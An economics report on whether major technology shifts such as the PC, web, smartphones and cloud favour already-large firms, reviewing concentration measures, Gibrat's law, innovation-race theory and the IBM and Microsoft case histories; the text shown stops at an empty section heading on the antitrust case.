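# Do Major Technology Shifts Favour Already-Large Firms? Evidence from Computing, the Internet, Smartphones and Cloud, and What It Implies for AI

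## What it means for a technology shift to favour large firms

A technology shift is a change in the basic technology on which companies build many different products. Computing has gone through several since the 1970s. The personal computer went on sale to hobbyists in 1975 and spread through offices after IBM launched its own model in 1981. The World Wide Web opened to the public in 1991, and most people first used it after the Netscape browser came out in 1994. Cloud computing, in which a company rents storage and processing power over the internet instead of owning the machines, became a separate business in 2006, when Amazon began selling both. The smartphone in its present touchscreen form arrived with Apple's iPhone in 2007, and phones running Google's Android software followed in 2008. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) began much earlier, but AI reached a mass public as a general-purpose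 product in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

At each technology shift, people have asked whether companies that were already large would grow further or lose their place to newcomers, and they tend to answer with an example. Nokia, the Finnish company that led the world in mobile phones, lost that business within a few years of the iPhone's launch. Microsoft, which built its business on personal-computer software, is still one of the world's largest companies after the web, the smartphone and the cloud. Two examples are little evidence, and both are ambiguous. Nokia's customers went mostly to phones running software from Apple and Google, which were already large, so its loss shows that a shift can hurt the leader of the old market but is hardly evidence that shifts hurt large firms in general. Microsoft survived as a company but failed in phones. "Favour large firms"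 needs a more exact definition before either example can be used as evidence.

### Persistence, concentration and growth

A technology shift can favour large firms in at least three senses. The same companies may stay on top (persistence), the few largest firms, whoever they are, may take more of a market's sales (concentration), or large firms may grow faster on average than small ones (growth). None of these implies the others.

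Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Three firms with shares of 40, 30 and 30 give 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. If a newcomer takes 60% of that market, one old firm disappears and the other two fall to 20% each, the index rises to 4,400 even though the old leader has lost its place. Concentration can also fall while the leader stays on top. If the leader keeps its 40% and three smaller firms split the rest equally, the index falls from 3,400 to 2,800.

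In real markets too, concentration can be stable without individual firms' positions persisting. *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares* (Davies and Geroski, 1997) used data on more than 200 leading British firms from 1979 to 1986 and found that concentration was typically fairly stable, although the firms' individual shares changed considerably.

Over a longer span, the gap between the success of large firms as a group and the survival of individual ones is wider. *Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) traces the largest American industrial companies on *Fortune* magazine's 1955 list and finds that only 21% were still on the 2018 list. Another 21% had become part of companies that bought them, which may or may not count as survival, since some were in trouble when they were sold. Yet a related working paper by Ma, Zhang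 and Zimmermann, summarised in Conversable Economist's *The Growth of Big Business* (2026), documents that sales, income and capital became increasingly concentrated in the largest firms over the past century across many market economies. These figures cover whole economies or very broad sectors, and a firm can grow relative to the economy without gaining share in any one market.

A generation of firms can also stay dominant while the leading firms within it change. Companies founded between 1880 and 1920 made up 137 of the 388 industrial firms on the 2018 list, but only 50 of those 137 had ranked among the top 388 industrials in 1955, and the rest rose later. Ma and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a model in which a new, more scalable technology becomes cheap to adopt and firms then learn by using it. Because the model assumes that only new firms can choose the technology, it is not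 independent evidence that established firms cannot adapt. The firm data also show no such dominant generation in American retail and wholesale.

Liu (2021), in *Firm Dynamics and Innovation*, connects persistence with concentration by splitting any rise in the top firms' share of sales into growth by firms already at the top and the replacement of old top firms by bigger new ones. Liu uses this split to estimate a model of how firms rise and fall, and attributes most of the growth in top shares to firms' own innovation. This does not quite show that incumbents have the advantage, because newcomers also grow through their own innovation as they rise.

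To judge whether a market leader has lasted unusually long, we need to know how long it would be expected to lead by chance. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, used a benchmark in which the gap between the top two firms follows a random walk, with no tendency to widen or close. Even then, one firm usually stays ahead for a surprisingly long time. Sutton compared this benchmark with 45 Japanese manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1999. Over one 15-year period, the random walk implied that the second firm would overtake the leader in 14.7 industries, and it did so in 11. That is a little more persistence than expected by chance, but 11 is within the range that chance could produce (9.4 to 18.9). In another test, Sutton took the 18 industries where the two firms had drawn level early enough to follow them afterwards, and split the remaining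 years in half. The random walk implied a further change of places during the second half in nine of these industries, but it happened in only five, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The individual industries are perhaps more instructive than the average. Technology changed rapidly in both cash registers and pocket calculators, but with different results. In cash registers, electronic machines displaced older ones, computer networks then displaced the electronic machines, and market shares swung sharply as one firm after another gained a technical edge. In pocket calculators, the top two firms stepped up their innovation and gained share while the smaller firms declined. Sutton concluded that any average across industries depends heavily on which industries it includes.

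### Odds for one firm and odds for a class

Suppose five incumbents face a new technology and each has a 10% chance of ending up as the leader. A thousand start-ups share the other 50%, so each has a 0.05% chance. Start-ups as a group win as often as incumbents do, but any one incumbent is 200 times as likely to win as any one start-up. A count of winners over many such contests would therefore show a roughly even split, even though an incumbent is always the best choice for someone betting on a single company.

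A start-up can have far worse odds of leading than an incumbent but far higher expected growth. Suppose the leader gains $10 billion in new yearly sales. An incumbent that already sells $10 billion a year, keeps those sales whatever happens, and has a 10% chance of leading can expect $11 billion on average, or growth of 10%. A start-up that sells $1 million, has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading, and loses everything otherwise can expect $5 million on average, five times its current sales. These numbers are invented, but the average outcome for real start-ups also depends on a few enormous successes, and the typical outcome is far below it.

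### Gibrat's law

The usual baseline for the growth question is Gibrat's law, which the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. It holds that a firm's growth rate is independent of its size, so a firm with ten employees and a firm with ten thousand have the same chance of growing by 20% next year. If S is a firm's size this year, its size next year is S × (1 + g), where every firm draws its growth rate g from the same distribution.

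Concentration can rise even when large firms grow no faster on average than small ones. Suppose four firms each have 25% of a market, for a concentration index of 2,500, and every year half the firms of any given size grow by a fifth while the other half shrink by a fifth. After one year the shares are 30, 30, 20 and 20, and the index is 2,600. After two years they are 36, 24, 24 and 16, and the index is 2,704. Average growth was zero at every size, but concentration rose because random differences in growth accumulated. A rise in concentration after a technology shift is therefore not enough to show that the shift favoured large firms. *Size and The Growth of Firms* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 1965) described a long increase in industrial concentration that took place largely while Gibrat's law still held. Large firms grew significantly faster than small ones only in the last decade of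 its data.

Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, in *Gibrat's Law*, reviewed about 60 studies and concluded that the law is neither generally valid nor systematically wrong. It fits some sectors, particularly services, and the largest firms. Among smaller firms that survive, the smaller ones mostly grow faster. One of the studies, by Evans, followed 42,339 American manufacturing firms from 1976 to 1980 and found that growth fell with size in 89% of industries and with age in 76%. Another, on Italian firms, rejected the law overall but accepted it for firms with more than 45 employees. For newly founded small firms, *Does Gibrat's Law Hold in the Case of Young, Small Firms?*, by Lotti, Santarelli and Vivarelli, found that the law failed in some Italian manufacturing industries but not in others.

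In its strict form, the law applies to the spread of growth rates as well as the average, and it holds less well for the spread. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) notes that large firms grow more steadily, possibly because they are more diversified. In Sutton's Japanese data, the typical percentage swing in a firm's market share shrank with the square root of that share, so a firm with 40% of a market was about half as volatile as a firm with 10%. So even if average growth were the same at every size, the most spectacular rises and collapses, which are also the ones people remember, would come mainly from small firms.

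A company's own growth is different from its contribution to the growth of the economy. Boppart, Klenow and colleagues (2026) estimate this contribution in *Idea Rents and Firm Growth*. In their model, the largest listed American firms contribute less than their share of sales would suggest, though those firms could still be growing quickly themselves.

### Survivors and hindsight

Comparisons of growth by firm size can easily overstate the growth of small firms, because small firms fail more often and failed firms drop out of the data. Suppose that of 100 small firms of equal size, 20 close and the other 80 grow by 25%, leaving total sales unchanged, while 100 large firms all survive and do not grow. A researcher who looks only at survivors will find that small firms grew by 25% and large firms by nothing, but counting each closure as growth of minus 100% brings average growth to zero for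 both groups.

In Spanish manufacturing between 1990 and 1995, larger firms failed less often but grew more slowly if they survived. These effects roughly cancelled out, according to a study by Fariñas and Moreno included in the survey by Santarelli and colleagues, so average growth was similar across firm sizes once failures were counted, as Gibrat's law predicts. Counting failures does not always bring results closer to the law. In his early study of American steel, oil refining and tyres, Mansfield rejected it in four of ten cases among surviving firms and in seven of ten when he included firms that had left. Whether to count failures depends on the question. They matter to a worker deciding whether to join a small firm, but not to someone who wants to know how fast small firms grow if they survive.

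The same distortion affected research on whether entering a market first is an advantage, because earlier studies had left out pioneers that no longer existed. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half the pioneers had failed, and that pioneers' average market share was much lower than other studies had reported.

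Company histories have a related weakness, because writers tend to prefer the fall of a giant to the story of one that adopted the new technology on time and carried on. Hindsight also affects which technologies are called shifts. An innovation that the leading firms absorbed easily may never be called one, so a list of famous shifts probably overrepresents upheaval. The remedy is to choose the firms or technologies before the outcome is known and then follow all of them. The starting date still matters, because the largest companies of 1955 had little room to rise in the rankings and plenty of room to fall, while a list of today's largest companies consists of firms that grew.

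### Suppliers, adopters and large newcomers

A supplier sells the new technology, and an adopter uses it to make or sell something else. Apple supplies smartphones, and a bank that offers a phone app is an adopter. One company can be both. Google adopted machine learning to predict which advertisements people would click on, and it is also a supplier because it sells other companies access to its AI models. The two groups can fare differently in the same shift. For example, three giant firms might end up selling nearly all cloud computing, while thousands of small firms might gain from no longer having to buy their own servers. Concentration would then rise among suppliers and could fall among adopters. Each shift has only a handful of important suppliers, so researchers have to study them mostly through case histories, but there are thousands of adopters, enough to study statistically.

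Among suppliers, an incumbent is a firm that already sold the previous generation of products in the market concerned. An entrant is new to that market but need not be a new or small firm. The legal scholar Scott Hemphill, in *Disruptive Incumbents* (2019), uses the term "disruptive incumbent" for an established firm that brings new competition to a market next to its own. This report counts such a firm as an entrant. Hemphill argues that it can draw on a big company's money, staff and long planning horizon without fearing cannibalisation, the loss of its old sales to its own new product.

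Android is the clearest success among the cases. Google bought the small company behind it in 2005, and by 2019 the software ran about 76% of the world's mobile devices. Amazon's cloud business, which grew out of an effort to tidy up the retailer's own computing, had sales of $25.7 billion in 2018. Microsoft's search engine Bing did less well. After a massive investment, it had a quarter of American searches in 2019, against just over 60% for Google. Google+, Google's attempt at a social network to rival Facebook, failed. Hemphill picked these cases to illustrate an argument about competition law, so they don't show how often large entrants succeed. They do show that some entrants are already large firms. A simple count of incumbents against entrants would hide this, because it would treat Google's entry into phones the same as that of a start-up with two founders and no revenue.

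## Economic theory on why size helps or hurts

When Google entered the phone business, it had a large company's money and staff and no phone sales to lose. A large incumbent has similar resources but also has sales of an old product that it could lose, and economists have long disagreed about whether this combination makes it more or less likely to lead in the new product. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms offer a more stable base for research than small competitive ones. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of the debate since then, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it invests in research minus the profit it would earn if it didn't. Most of the disagreement about incentives is over how much the incumbent would earn if it didn't invest.

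### What the incumbent gains

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from an old product, and the only seller of a new product would earn 120. If nobody else can invent the new product, the incumbent gains only 20 by introducing it, because the new profit replaces the old one. A firm with no old profits would gain the full 120. A research project that costs 50 would therefore lose the incumbent 30 but earn the newcomer 70. This argument comes from Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), and economists now call it the replacement effect.

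Arrow's own model was about inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce, and there the gap can be much narrower. Suppose customers buy 40 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 20 to make. A monopolist does best by charging 30 and selling 10 units, for a profit of 100. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 18, the monopolist does best by charging 29 and selling 11 units, for a profit of 121, a gain of 21. In a competitive industry, the price would already be 20 and customers would buy 20 units. An inventor could charge producers a royalty of at most 2 per unit, because they could always go back to the old method. The inventor would therefore collect 40, which is about twice the monopolist's gain rather than six times. The inventor can earn a monopolist's full profit only if the invention is what economists call drastic, meaning the new method is so much better that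 the old one no longer limits the price.

Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less from a cost-cutting invention of any size than an inventor in a competitive market would. But he assumed that "only the monopoly itself can invent", and he treated a temporary monopoly that newcomers could challenge as closer to competition. His result therefore compares two kinds of market and does not predict who would win a race between an incumbent and an entrant.

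The result can also fail for new products, because a firm can often sell them alongside the old ones. An incumbent that sold the old product to thrifty customers and the new one to everyone else might earn 150 in total, a gain of 50. An entrant selling the new product in competition with the incumbent's old one might earn only 45. Gilbert describes a model by Greenstein and Ramey in which the incumbent has more to gain than an entrant for this reason. *Product Innovation Incentives* presents another model, in which a monopolist gains more than a new competitor would if and only if the new product is of higher quality than the old one.

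### A race against an entrant

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the incumbent is safe from entry. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the patent on a new technology, and whichever spends more on research is certain to get it. Suppose the incumbent earns 100 before the race and would earn 120, before research spending, if it won and kept the market to itself. If the entrant wins, the two share the market, with the incumbent earning 50 and the entrant 45. The incumbent will therefore spend up to 120 − 50 = 70 to win, but the entrant only up to 45, so the incumbent wins by spending slightly more than 45. That leaves it with about 75, less than the 100 it earned before the race but more than the 50 it would have earned after losing.

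The incumbent outbids the entrant whenever a sole seller's profit (120) is more than the two competitors' combined profits (50 + 45 = 95). This is usually true, because competition tends to reduce the total profit in a market. Investing early to keep a rival out is called preemption, and it can be profitable even if the incumbent never uses the invention. If the new product were no better than the old one, so that a sole seller still earned 100, keeping the entrant out would be worth 50 to the incumbent (100 − 50), more than the 45 the entrant would earn by competing. Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) call patents on such unused inventions "sleeping patents".

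Preemption works only if the entrant cannot get into the market without the patent. If either of two patents would let the entrant in, the incumbent would have to outbid it for both, at a cost of about 90. That would leave the incumbent with 30, less than the 50 it would earn by letting the entrant in. The incumbent must also have a monopoly to protect. Gilbert cites a model by Vickers in which several similar firms already compete and the invention lowers costs only slightly. In that model, an outsider will pay more for the patent than any existing firm will.

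Spending more on research does not guarantee success. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) models it as only improving a firm's chances, with the timing of the invention uncertain. Until the invention arrives, the incumbent keeps earning its existing profits, which success would end.

Suppose the new product makes the old one worthless, so the winner earns 120 and the loser nothing. Let q be the chance that the entrant succeeds if the incumbent doesn't. An incumbent that fails to invent the product can still expect to earn (1 − q) × 100, so success is worth 120 − (1 − q) × 100 to it, or 20 + 100q. If q is 0.3, that is 50. Success is worth 120 to the entrant, which has no old profits to lose. The incumbent has as much to gain as the entrant only if the entrant is certain to succeed when the incumbent doesn't. This is a simplified, single-period version of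 the race, but in the full model too, the incumbent invests less than the entrant and gets the patent less than half the time.

The result can reverse if the old product keeps some of its value. With the profits from the Gilbert–Newbery example, success is worth 20 + 50q to the incumbent and 45 to the entrant, so the incumbent has more to gain if q is above one half. The incumbent's gain is 20 when q is zero, as in Arrow's analysis, and 70 when q is one, as in Gilbert and Newbery's. The two analyses therefore differ largely over how likely entry is and how much damage it would do. An incumbent that wrongly thinks entry is unlikely will invest too little, even if its other calculations are correct. Gilbert notes that when the old technology remains a close substitute, one can easily construct plausible examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate, even though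 success is uncertain.

The order in which firms act can also matter. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* models an innovation race that anyone may join, in which the incumbent commits to its research spending before the others do. If the incumbent spends less, more outsiders join, so holding back does little to prolong its old profits. The replacement effect therefore disappears, and the incumbent invests more than any one outsider, although the outsiders together could still invest more than the incumbent.

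Reinganum's model also assumes that past research gives a firm no lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that if research accumulates and its results are predictable, even a tiny lead can make rivals give up. When results are uncertain, the lead is less secure, and Gilbert describes simulations by Doraszelski in which the leader relaxes while the follower works harder to catch up. In either case, an incumbent has a head start in a technology shift only if what it learned from the old product is useful for the new one.

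### Old knowledge and new products

In 1986, the management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson distinguished technological changes that enhance a firm's competence by building on its existing skills from those that destroy that competence by requiring new ones. Incumbents should do well when their skills carry over and badly when they don't. But firms can sometimes acquire new skills, for example by hiring people or working with universities. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of cancer-drug research, therefore argues that a firm's access to new skills matters as well as the loss of its old ones.

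Some changes seem minor but still ruin leading firms. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explained this by distinguishing a product's components from its architecture, the way those components fit together. For a company that makes large ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation, and central air conditioning is a radical one that requires new components and new engineering. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but they affect each other in new ways now that the machine is small and stands in the room.

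Architectural innovation, which changes how a product's parts fit together, is difficult for established firms because they organise themselves around the product they already make. For example, the engineers who design a fan's motor and blade meet every week because those two parts interact. They learn which facts about the other part they need and stop asking about the rest, which saves a lot of time as long as the design stays the same. When the design changes, they keep meeting but may discuss the wrong things. The change is less obvious than a radical innovation would be, so they may not notice the problem until the product fails.

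Henderson and Clark studied this in the photolithographic aligner industry. Aligners position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer so that light can print a circuit on it. Their architecture changed four times between the 1960s and the mid-1980s, and each time a new entrant took the lead. Kasper Instruments, one of the firms that lost out, supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In a contact aligner, the mask touches the wafer, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners avoid this by holding the mask slightly above the wafer, but the gap has to be extremely precise, and that precision depends on how the gap-setting mechanism works with the rest of the machine.

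Kasper slightly modified its existing mechanism and sold it as a proximity aligner. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper mostly blamed their own processing errors, which had usually caused the trouble with its older machines. Its engineers examined Canon's redesigned aligner and concluded that it was a copy of theirs. Kasper left the industry in 1981. Canon accounted for 67% of all proximity aligner sales through 1986, and Kasper for 8%. Later leaders had similar trouble. Perkin-Elmer had 78% of sales of the next type of machine but only 10% of the type after that, where GCA led with 55%. In the following generation, GCA had only 12% and Nikon had 70%.

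These cases show how an incumbent can fail, but not how often. Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of top management. Canon and Nikon entered this market as established camera makers, not start-ups.

Nearly every leader invested heavily in the next generation of machines, so a lack of incentive does not seem to explain the failures. Henderson later compared incentives and ability in the same industry. According to AcaWiki's summary of that study, *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, established firms invested more than entrants in economically incremental innovations, but their research was much less effective. Incumbents may also face diseconomies of scope, the extra costs of running an old and a new business that must share something such as a brand.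 Clayton Christensen attributed incumbents' failures in disk drives to the demands of their existing customers.

### Why the inventor may not get the profit

A newcomer can build the better product and still lose to established firms. In 1973 EMI, a British maker of records and electronics, brought to the United States the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. Its inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1979, but by then EMI had lost its market lead, and it soon left the business. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI was not equipped to provide. General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service, and they could work out how to copy the scanner's main features once it was on the market.

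Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, argues that who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can imitate it and who owns the complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and repair services. Some are generic, so an inventor can easily hire a firm that has them. Running shoes, for example, need little special equipment apart from the moulds for the soles. Other assets are specialised, such as the repair facilities that Mazda's rotary engine needed, which would have been of little use without the engine.

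If an invention is hard to copy, its inventor can license it or take the time to build whatever else is needed. If it is easy to copy and needs specialised assets, the owners of those assets are in the stronger position and, in an extreme case, could take all the profit. Suppose a start-up invents the new product in the running example but can reach customers only through the incumbent's sales network. It can bargain with the incumbent over the 120 if it has a strong patent, but otherwise the incumbent can make its own version. Teece concludes that large firms often do well with mediocre technology because they are more likely to own the right assets when a new product arrives.

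The advantage tends to grow as an industry matures. Early on, firms compete over what the product should look like, and few know which specialised assets they will need. Once most of the market has settled on one design, price matters more and large-scale production becomes worthwhile. A shift can also make old assets useless. For example, a chain of shops is little help in selling downloaded software.

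### Forces that reward scale

A large firm can spread a fixed cost over more sales. Suppose a new production system costs $5 million to install and saves $1 per unit. A firm that makes 10 million units a year recovers the cost in six months, while a firm that makes 500,000 needs ten years. The studies that Gilbert reviewed gave modest support to the idea that better production methods are more profitable for large businesses. This advantage matters most for firms that adopt a technology, and it depends on how the supplier charges. If the supplier rents out the system for 50 cents a unit, both firms save 50 cents a unit and the large one has no advantage.

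Among suppliers, fixed costs limit how many firms can survive. If all the sellers of a new product together earn 120 before paying for its development, and each must spend 30 to develop it, at most four can cover their costs. If each must spend 60, at most two can. Gilbert credits Sutton with the general argument that costs firms cannot recover set a minimum level of concentration. This argument limits the number of firms but does not show whether they will be incumbents or entrants.

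Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, can also concentrate a market. Suppose a messaging service is worth 20 to each user for its features and another 50 because all their friends use it. A new service has features worth 40 but no users. If everyone moved, each user would get 90 instead of 70, but anyone who moves alone gets only 40. So people stay where they are. This protects the incumbent only if the new product competes for the same network. If a technology shift requires everyone to start again, for example by building new contact lists on a new kind of device, an entrant can win the new network and become just as hard to displace.

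Data can have a similar effect. A firm with many users learns from their behaviour, improves its product and attracts more users. How long this advantage lasts depends on how much additional data helps. In simple statistical estimates, four times as much data only halves the typical error. If a small firm's error is 2%, a rival with four times the data has an error of 1%, which customers may notice. If both firms have a hundred times as much data, the errors are 0.2% and 0.1%, a difference customers probably won't notice. For the advantage to carry over to a new product, the old data must also be relevant to it.

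Large firms may find it easier to finance risky research. Arrow pointed out that insuring an inventor against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed, and that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though he called this an imperfect solution. For example, a project that costs 10 and has a one in ten chance of returning 150 is profitable on average, but a firm that can afford only one such project will lose its money nine times out of ten. A firm that runs 50 of them has about a one in four chance of making a loss and almost no chance of losing everything. Investors can also spread their risk by holding shares in many start-ups, so the large firm's advantage is smaller where such funding is plentiful.

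Finally, a large firm that loses the race may be able to buy the winner. In the Gilbert–Newbery example, the patent is worth 45 to the entrant and 70 to the incumbent, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, Salant (1982) argued that if firms can sell their patents, the more efficient entrant wins the race and preemptive patenting never happens. This reverses the prediction about who invents the product, but the incumbent can still end up as its only seller. However, competition authorities may block the purchase, and the incumbent has to recognise which rival is worth buying. Kasper's engineers thought Canon's machine was a copy of their own, so they would have been unlikely to recommend paying much for it.

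### Conditions and predictions

These arguments predict different outcomes under different conditions:

| Condition | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| The new product replaces the old one, and entry seems unlikely | The incumbent invests less than a newcomer would |
| Entry seems likely, the incumbent can block it, and the old product would keep some value | The incumbent invests more than the entrant |
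| Existing skills carry over to the new product | Incumbents keep their lead |
| Familiar components have to work together in a new way | Entrants gain, even if incumbents invest heavily |
| The product is easy to copy and needs specialised assets | The owners of those assets gain, and they are often large firms |
| Development costs are high, or network effects are strong | Concentration rises, but incumbents stay ahead only if their advantages carry over |
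| Adopters must pay a large fixed cost | Large adopters gain more than small ones |
| Adopters pay according to use | The advantage of large adopters shrinks |
| Incumbents can identify and buy successful rivals | Incumbents stay large even when entrants invent the product |

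## IBM and the personal computer, Microsoft and the web

Kasper failed partly because its engineers did not see what was new about Canon's machine, whereas IBM in the early 1980s and Microsoft in the mid-1990s each recognised an important new technology. Each set up a large separate organisation to develop it and did very well at first, but later pulled back and left most of the new business to others. The puzzle is why firms that could do what the entrants did, and had far more money, stopped doing it. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) studies these two companies because they were well managed and their histories are well documented.

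### IBM enters the PC business

In the 1970s IBM dominated computing for large organisations with its mainframes, the big central machines that ran systems such as airline reservations. It was rarely the first to sell a new technology. Its sales force found out what customers wanted, and IBM then released a reliable, expensive version that worked with the machines they already owned. Personal computers were irrelevant to this business while their buyers were hobbyists and game players. But in the late 1970s office workers began using Apple computers to run VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, and many of them worked for IBM's customers.

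IBM had recently learned that internal compromise could hurt a product. It had designed the 4300 computer to compete with smaller machines from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), but the mainframe division insisted on keeping some mainframe technology. The result was only partly compatible with IBM's mainframes and cost more than DEC's machines, and customers largely rejected it. So when a small IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, proposed a personal computer, the chief executive, Frank Cary, let the group work almost as a separate company. Other senior managers could object to its plans only if they were ready to travel to headquarters, possibly the next day, to defend the objection. None did in the following year.

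IBM's PC group had less than a year to produce a computer, while the company's normal process might have taken two or three years. The group bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which had 32 employees when IBM first called. It gave out technical details so that other companies could make software and add-on parts, and it sold the machine through Sears and ComputerLand stores. The official forecast was just over 200,000 sales, but the first models sold several million. By 1984 the division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

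Young companies lost the most at this stage. Bresnahan (2004) points out in *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* that the dominant sellers of personal computers, operating systems, spreadsheets and word processors had all been entrepreneurial firms, and that new leaders replaced them within a few years of the IBM PC's launch in 1981. IBM was a large entrant in personal computers, as Google later was in phones, though IBM would count as an incumbent if the market were defined more broadly.

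### Why IBM pulled back

The PC division's mistakes became a problem for the rest of IBM. In 1983 the division launched the PCjr, a home computer with a widely ridiculed keyboard. It sold badly by IBM's standards, though a small firm would have been pleased with the sales. A later model had faulty hard drives from its only supplier. Such failures were a normal result of working quickly, but large organisations were now buying both PCs and mainframes from IBM. The mainframe managers feared that these customers would begin to doubt the reliability of all IBM's products. IBM's sales force also complained that it earned no commission when Sears sold a PC to one of its customers.

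IBM began to rein in the division in 1983 and officially ended its independence in January 1985. Other parts of the company now reviewed its plans, and new models came out later than competitors' and at high prices. Compaq, which made IBM-compatible "clones", was the first to sell a PC with Intel's new 80386 processor. IBM then tried to regain control of the market with a new line, the PS/2, built around a proprietary internal design called Micro Channel. IBM's mainframe managers liked the design because it would help PCs retrieve data from mainframes. But few PC buyers needed that yet, and their old expansion cards did not fit the new machines.

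IBM expected the clone makers to pay licence fees for Micro Channel, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. Instead, in 1988, a group of them, including Compaq and Hewlett-Packard, announced an alternative design that still accepted the old cards. By 1994 IBM had lost first place in PC sales. The Windows operating system gave Microsoft the control over the PC standard that IBM had wanted.

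Bresnahan and colleagues reject the popular explanation that IBM lost the PC business by buying its main components from Intel and Microsoft. They argue that IBM could not have entered in time without outside parts, and that the open design was why so many firms made products for its PC. In their view, the reorganisation made the loss of leadership inevitable. That seems too strong, since the open design also allowed other firms to sell clones, which would have competed just as hard with an independent IBM division. The reorganisation clearly made the division slower, but nobody can say how much of the market a faster one would have kept.

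### How diseconomies of scope work

A company normally gains by sharing assets between its businesses. Unilever sells ice cream and deodorant through the same distribution channel, and IBM's name helped sell its first PCs. If sharing causes trouble, the company can usually build a second factory or sales force for the new business. But some assets belong to the company as a whole, and it can have only one of each. Bresnahan and colleagues give the example of a credit rating. In the 2008 financial crisis, losses at one small unit of the insurer AIG cut the whole group off from credit, however profitable its other divisions were.

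Reputation can work in the same way. Suppose an old business does best if customers think the company is careful, and a new one does best if they think it is fast. As separate companies, the two would earn 100 and 40. A single company with a reputation for care earns 100 from the old business but only 10 from the new one, or 110 in total. With a reputation for speed, it earns 65 and 40, or 105. The single company therefore does best to keep its reputation for care and neglect the new business, even though it then earns 30 less than the 140 that two separate companies would earn, a loss called a diseconomy of scope.

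None of the loss in this example is cannibalisation, because no customer gave up the old product for the new one. The loss comes from running both businesses in one company, so it would remain even if a rival were certain to enter, which would remove the replacement effect. IBM's history helps separate this explanation from cannibalisation, because the conflict broke out in 1983 and 1984, when PCs were not yet taking sales from mainframes.

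A "firm within a firm", such as IBM's Boca Raton group, can have its own staff, suppliers and rules, but outsiders still know who owns it. The maker of CP/M, then the leading PC operating system, was reluctant to work with IBM for fear of giving away its secrets, even though the PC group was behaving quite differently from the rest of the company. Top managers also cannot remove the conflict between divisions over the company's reputation by paying people differently. They cannot observe or specify everything a division head should do for the good of the whole company, so each head pushes for the reputation that suits his or her own division. The conflict grows with the new business and eventually somebody has to settle it, but only selling the new business would remove the cause.

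### Microsoft and the browser war

By 1994 Microsoft was in IBM's old position. Windows had about 100 million users, while perhaps 4 to 6 million people were connected to any wide-area network, many of them scientists and engineers. That April, employees proposed that Microsoft make a web browser. Top managers decided to build only basic internet connections into Windows and leave browsers to others. They expected online services to spread slowly, as homes got faster connections, and were preparing their own closed service, the Microsoft Network (MSN). Bill Gates, the chief executive, doubted that anyone could make much money from software for the open internet.

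Netscape's browser then spread much faster than Microsoft had expected. In April 1995 employees who had been working on the web without permission arranged an evening of browsing for Gates, who continued for much of the night. On 26 May Gates sent senior staff a memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave", in which he called the internet the most important development since the IBM PC, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 26th*. Gates later said Microsoft had decided in April 1994 to build the web into Windows. But The Register's *How Bill Gates discovered the Web* (1998) noted that an internal document from May 1995 described Microsoft's development work as chaotic, so any earlier decision had produced little.

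Microsoft released its first browser, Internet Explorer, in August 1995, nearly a year behind Netscape. It was a hastily modified version of a program from the University of Illinois. Microsoft then created a separate internet division, which grew to 4,500 people. The third version of Internet Explorer, released a year after the first, was only modestly worse than Netscape's browser, and the fourth, released in September 1997, nearly matched it. Like IBM, Microsoft could clearly do the technical work once it decided to.

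The browser division soon came into conflict with the rest of the company. It wanted to reach everyone, including people with Macintosh computers or old versions of Windows, while the Windows division wanted the browser to be a reason to buy Windows 95. The largest internet access provider, America Online (AOL), refused money to distribute Internet Explorer and instead demanded a place on the Windows desktop, where Microsoft's own online service, MSN, had special treatment. Microsoft agreed and gained many browser users through AOL, but MSN lost ground and many of its staff left.

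The deepest conflict was over programs that ran inside a browser. These programs could work on any kind of computer, so a better browser would give people less reason to buy Windows. As long as Netscape was a threat, top managers mostly sided with the browser division. Once Microsoft was winning, they ended the division's independence and put the Windows division in charge of the browser. Plans to make it work well on other systems faded, and several people who had pushed Microsoft towards the web left the company.

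Bresnahan and colleagues do not call this decision a mistake, because it protected Windows and Office, two of the most profitable products ever sold. But Microsoft is a less clear example of diseconomies of scope than IBM, because the browser threatened Windows sales from the start. The replacement effect could therefore explain much of the retreat without any conflict over reputation.

### What the antitrust case adds

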